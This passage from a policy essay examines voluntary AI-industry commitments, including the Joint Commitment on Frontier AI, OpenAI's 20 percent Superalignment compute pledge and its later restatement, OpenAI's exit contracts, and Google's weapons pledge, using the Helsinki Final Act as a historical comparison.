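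Opinions on the Joint Commitment divide along similar lines. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, sees it as a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, with some questions still open. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Liu compares voluntary rules to sandcastles and warns that keeping them indefinitely could lead to a decade of promises without enforceable accountability. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting a date for deciding whether to turn a promise into law.

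### Promises that gain force later

A symbolic promise can begin to constrain its maker if other people take it seriously. The Soviet government signed the non-binding Helsinki Final Act in 1975 mainly to get other states to accept the borders of postwar Europe. It also agreed to respect human rights and published the text at home. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record violations. Similar groups appeared in other countries, and Western governments raised their findings at later conferences. The Soviet authorities imprisoned Orlov and many others, so the promise did little to protect its first defenders. But it gave them a text that their government had signed, and some historians think their movement helped weaken communist rule.

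A more modest example is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. The company created a team called Superalignment for this work. The promise specified an amount and a period, but OpenAI did not publish accounts that would let outsiders check whether the company kept it.

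In May 2024 both leaders of the team left, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20 percent. In July five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Altman replied publicly on 1 August that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent to safety efforts "across the entire company".

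The pressure made OpenAI repeat a promise it might otherwise have let people forget. But the new version was easier to keep, because routine safety work on products could count toward it as well as research on controlling much more capable AI. Altman gave no figures for how much the company had spent so far.

Journalists had more success with OpenAI's exit contracts that same May, because they could print the clauses, while only OpenAI knew how it was dividing up its processors. Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

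Google's employees had less success defending the pledge on weapons and surveillance that they had won in 2018. In 2021 the company took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and Wildeford notes that it later dismissed employees who protested against the contract. The protesters could appeal to the pledge, which was still in force, but it did not protect their jobs.
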